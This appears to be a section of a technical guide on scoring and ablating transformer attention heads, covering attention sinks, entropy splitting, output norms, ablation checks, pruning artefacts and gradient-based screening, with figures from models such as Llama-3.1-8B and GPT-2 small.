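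In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest distinguishing sinks from useful words by looking for tokens that receive high attention and have a short value vector. Models with a learned sink need this search too. In DeepSeek-V4, for example, the first token still draws substantial attention alongside the learned sink, so both should count as sinks.

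Another approach is to look for unusually large entries in a token's residual-stream vector. Yoo and colleagues compared two such rules on Qwen2.5-Omni. The first flags a token if the magnitude of any entry is above 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer. It typically flagged one token per layer. The second, designed for models that process images, checks only a few fixed entries. In deeper layers it flagged most tokens, including those showing a helicopter when the question was whether a helicopter was visible. Printing the flagged tokens can quickly reveal this kind of failure.

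It is best to make one list of sink tokens for the whole model. If each head had its own list, limited to tokens with short value vectors in that head, the scores could never identify a head that attends to a sink and still has a large output.

A token on this list may still matter in some heads. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in Qwen3-8B. Doing this only in heads that gave the token more than 0.75 of their attention on average barely changed MMLU accuracy (75.42% to 75.46%), but doing it in every head reduced accuracy to 50.27%. They call the loss from zeroing it in every head negligible, a description that fits Qwen3-14B better, where accuracy fell from 79.05% to 74.67%.

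### Report the sink weight separately

For each query, add up the attention that goes to the listed sinks and call the total $a_i$. If there is one sink, the query's entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H_i = h(a_i) + (1 - a_i)\,H_i^{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(a) = -a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)$$

$H_i^{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy over the other tokens after rescaling their weights to sum to 1. The formula shows why total entropy alone is ambiguous. A mostly idle head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the sink and has a rest entropy of 4 nats has a total entropy of 0.73 nats. A head that puts no attention on the sink and focuses on a few words can have the same total, if its rest entropy is 0.73 nats.

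*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) found that the average attention entropy in Llama-3.1-8B was 1.21 nats with the first token included and 2.61 nats without it. Most of the apparent focus in this model therefore comes from the attention sink at the first token.

As the earlier worked example showed, rescaling can make a head look diffuse when the sink leaves it little attention to divide. One remedy is to weight each query by the attention that remains:

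$$\text{rest entropy} = \frac{\sum_i (1 - a_i)\,H_i^{\text{rest}}}{\sum_i (1 - a_i)}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.99 of its attention to the sink at nine positions out of ten and spreads the rest evenly over 100 tokens. At the tenth, it gives all its attention to one useful word. The plain average of the rest entropies is 4.14, so the head looks diffuse. The weighted average is 0.38, which better describes the head when it is active. The same weighting works for confidence. The average sink weight should appear next to both scores, because a rest entropy of 0.38 means something different for a head active at one position in ten than for one that is always active.

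### Add the output norm

The layer-relative output norm is needed because the sink weight doesn't determine the size of the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much each token contributes to an attention layer's output, counting only the part that points in the output's direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention but made only 0.142 of the contribution. (The paper prints identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.)

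They also found that the sink's value vector tends to point away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. The two partly cancel, so a head's output is smallest when the sink weight is somewhat below 1. Suppose the sink's value vector has length 0.3, the weighted average of the others has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output then has length 0.30 when the sink gets all the attention and 0.27 when it gets 0.88 of it.

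This cancellation seems useful to the model. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. This fits the damage Fu and colleagues saw when they zeroed the vector in every head, and is another reason not to assume that a sink contributes nothing.

### Look at the spread across inputs

Averaging a score across texts can hide a head that is idle on most texts and important on a few. Recording the 5th and 95th percentiles of every score for each head across texts, separately for prose, code and other kinds of text, helps reveal such heads.

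Thresholds need the same care, because the right value can change with the dataset. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for thresholds that would select 15% of heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. For the first-token sink score, the threshold was 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. For the layer-relative output norm, it ranged only from 0.435 to 0.473. The sink score selected heads mostly in later layers on MMLU, but on PIQA its selection included more than half the heads in one early layer.

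Text length matters too. In the same model, as each of three web texts grew longer, the share of heads with small outputs fluctuated and then settled, so scores from very short texts may be unreliable.

### Read the scores together

The combinations in this table are more informative than any single score. "Peaked" and "diffuse" describe the full attention pattern, and the list of sinks shows whether a peak falls on a sink or on content.

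| Scores | What they suggest | Ablation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked on a sink, small output | The head is idle on these texts | Zero ablation, on these texts and on others where the sink weight is lower |
| Peaked on content, large output | The head copies information from particular tokens | Resample ablation, using a text where those tokens differ |
| Diffuse, large output | The head combines many tokens, or adds a nearly constant vector | Zero ablation and mean ablation, compared |
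| Peaked on a sink, large output | The head adds nearly the same vector at every position | Zero ablation and mean ablation, then zeroing only the sink's value vector in that head |

Comparing zero and mean ablation shows whether a head's constant output matters. The model mainly depends on the constant part if only zero ablation does harm, and on the part that changes with the text if both do similar harm. Bair and colleagues compared the two ablations on five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for mathematics. Zero ablation lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6 points and mean ablation by 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions, so most of the damage came from losing the part that changes with the text.

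In a head that attends mostly to a sink token and has a large output, zeroing the sink's value vector removes the sink's contribution but keeps what the head takes from other tokens. If this harms the model as much as removing the whole head, the head's importance comes from the sink's value vector.

A head whose attention is peaked on content and whose output is large may still be unhelpful. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small, again on predicting which of two named people received an object. Removing 30% of its feed-forward neurons cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 17.7%. One head that normally copies the right name now gave 0.051 of its attention to that name and 0.650 to the wrong one. The head was still focused, and the average entropy of all heads had risen by only 0.173 nats.

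### Ablate heads from every part of the range

The sample of heads to remove should include some with high, middling and low scores, from every layer. Removing only the heads that look important can show that some of them don't matter, but any important heads with misleading scores would go untested.

Testing a small sample of low-scoring heads gives only a loose limit on how many of them are important. Suppose 700 heads look unimportant, and researchers remove 60 of them one at a time and find no effect. With 95% confidence, at most about 5% of the group is important, which could still be 35 heads.

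To cover more components per run, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, rank all components by an estimate that takes little compute and test the top ones directly. They then replace the outputs of random subsets of the rest and use the results to put an upper limit on the size of any effect they missed. If each subset contains half of the 700 heads, the chance that ten subsets all leave out a given head is about 1 in 1,000. The method is less sensitive when heads in the same subset have opposite effects, since these can cancel.

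### Check the ablation itself

A faulty ablation can make a score look better or worse than it is. One such fault, described in the previous section, is zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output after the output projection has mixed the heads. Huang found this error in existing code for GPT-2 small. The correct place to zero a head is the input to the projection, where each head still has its own slice.

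The effects from the wrong ablation and the correct one had a correlation of 0.057 in GPT-2 small and 0.001 in DistilGPT2, a smaller model. The two top-five lists had no heads in common in either model.

Huang's code tests that the ablation zeroes exactly one slice, leaves the rest unchanged and has no effect once switched off. Another useful check is that the layer's output changes by the negative of the head's written output.

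*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses a broader check: every removal order must end at the same performance once all heads are removed. This can catch a list that omits or repeats heads, but it would not catch the error Huang found, because zeroing every slice of the final output also gives the same result in any order. Each slice must also be one head wide. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share keys and values, so code that divides the projection's input by the number of key-value heads would remove four heads at a time.

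Accuracy can hide the effect of removing a head. Huang used a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. GPT-2 small got 99.5% right on this task and 0% on simple addition. Its accuracy on addition can't fall any further, and its accuracy on copying may not change even if the model becomes much less confident. If removing a head lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still ranks that word first, so accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.41.

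Testing heads on the examples used to choose them exaggerates their importance. Even if no head had any effect, the five largest of 144 noisy measurements would average about two standard errors above zero. Huang therefore chose the top five heads on 100 examples and measured them on another 100.

The comparison heads should come from the same layers, since four of Huang's top five were in the first two layers, where removing any head may be unusually disruptive. On the new examples, Huang's top five had an average effect of 0.412, while 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers averaged 0.051. None of those sets reached 0.412, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance or to the choice of layers.

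These comparisons needed no extra runs, because Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time. A claim about removing several heads together needs matched sets that the researchers actually remove together. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* defines the effect of a set $S$ this way:

$$E(S) = \bar{r} - t$$

Here $t$ is the task score without the chosen heads, and $\bar{r}$ is the average score after removing matched random sets. That study used three random sets, which may be too few when results vary widely. When Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop on GSM8K was 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

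Huang used only zero ablation. Repeating the test with mean or resample ablation would show how much the ranking depends on that choice.

### Compute the scores before pruning

Scores from a pruned model can reflect the pruning itself. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed heads from GPT-2 small by setting the heads' weights to zero, including those that produce queries and keys. Every token then gets the same match score, so a removed head's attention becomes uniform. On the name task, removed heads gave 0.067 of their attention to one name and 0.133 to the other, which is what uniform attention over 15 tokens would give if the second name appears twice.

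Removing the 70% of heads with the smallest query weights raised the average entropy of all heads from 2.013 to 3.561 nats and lowered the average attention on the first token from 0.421 to 0.098. The model was not retrained, so these changes do not mean that it had learned to spread its attention.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the rise came from the removed heads. If the surviving heads kept the original average entropy, the removed ones would need to average 4.3 nats to explain the total at 30% pruning, 4.3 at 50% and 4.2 at 70%. One would expect such close agreement if the removed heads had uniform attention and the others changed little on average.

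Layer-relative norms have a similar problem. If a layer has eight heads with equal output norms and four are zeroed, the layer average halves, and each remaining head's score rises from 1 to 2 even if its output is unchanged. Researchers can avoid both problems by scoring the intact model. If they need scores after pruning, they should leave the removed heads out of every average. Zeroing only a head's output doesn't change its own attention pattern, but it may change patterns in later layers.

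### When is a proxy good enough?

For a small model, a proxy saves little time. Huang's run on GPT-2 small took about 200 seconds on a laptop-class processor, including both tasks and the comparison with the faulty ablation. With 500 examples per task instead of 200, it took about seven minutes. When removing each head is this quick, the scores are more useful for describing heads than for choosing which ones to test.

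Proxies are more useful for screening large models, where each run takes a lot of computation and a few mistakes are acceptable because direct tests will follow. If there is enough memory for a backward pass, gradients are often a better screen. The method that Kramár and colleagues studied uses two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts to estimate the effect of replacing each component. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a gradient score correlated with the effects of directly modifying heads and needed over 96% less computation.

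Gradient estimates can also miss important components. Kramár and colleagues found that they often fail for queries and keys when attention is sharply peaked, because a small change to a query or key then barely changes the attention weights, while replacing it entirely may change them a lot. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) partly addresses this with a score that flags unreliable estimates. Correcting only the flagged estimates gave 97% of the benefit of correcting them all, with 28% of the computation.

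No proxy is enough to support a claim about what a particular head does, and even a careful ablation may not be enough. Removing Huang's top five heads clearly hurt the model on copying, but it also hurt it on addition. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, a gap that random sets of heads matched or exceeded about 8% of the time. In a larger run, the gap shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched or exceeded it 27% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these heads specialize in copying. Huang suggests using activation patching and testing how the heads' behavior depends on the input to find out what they compute.
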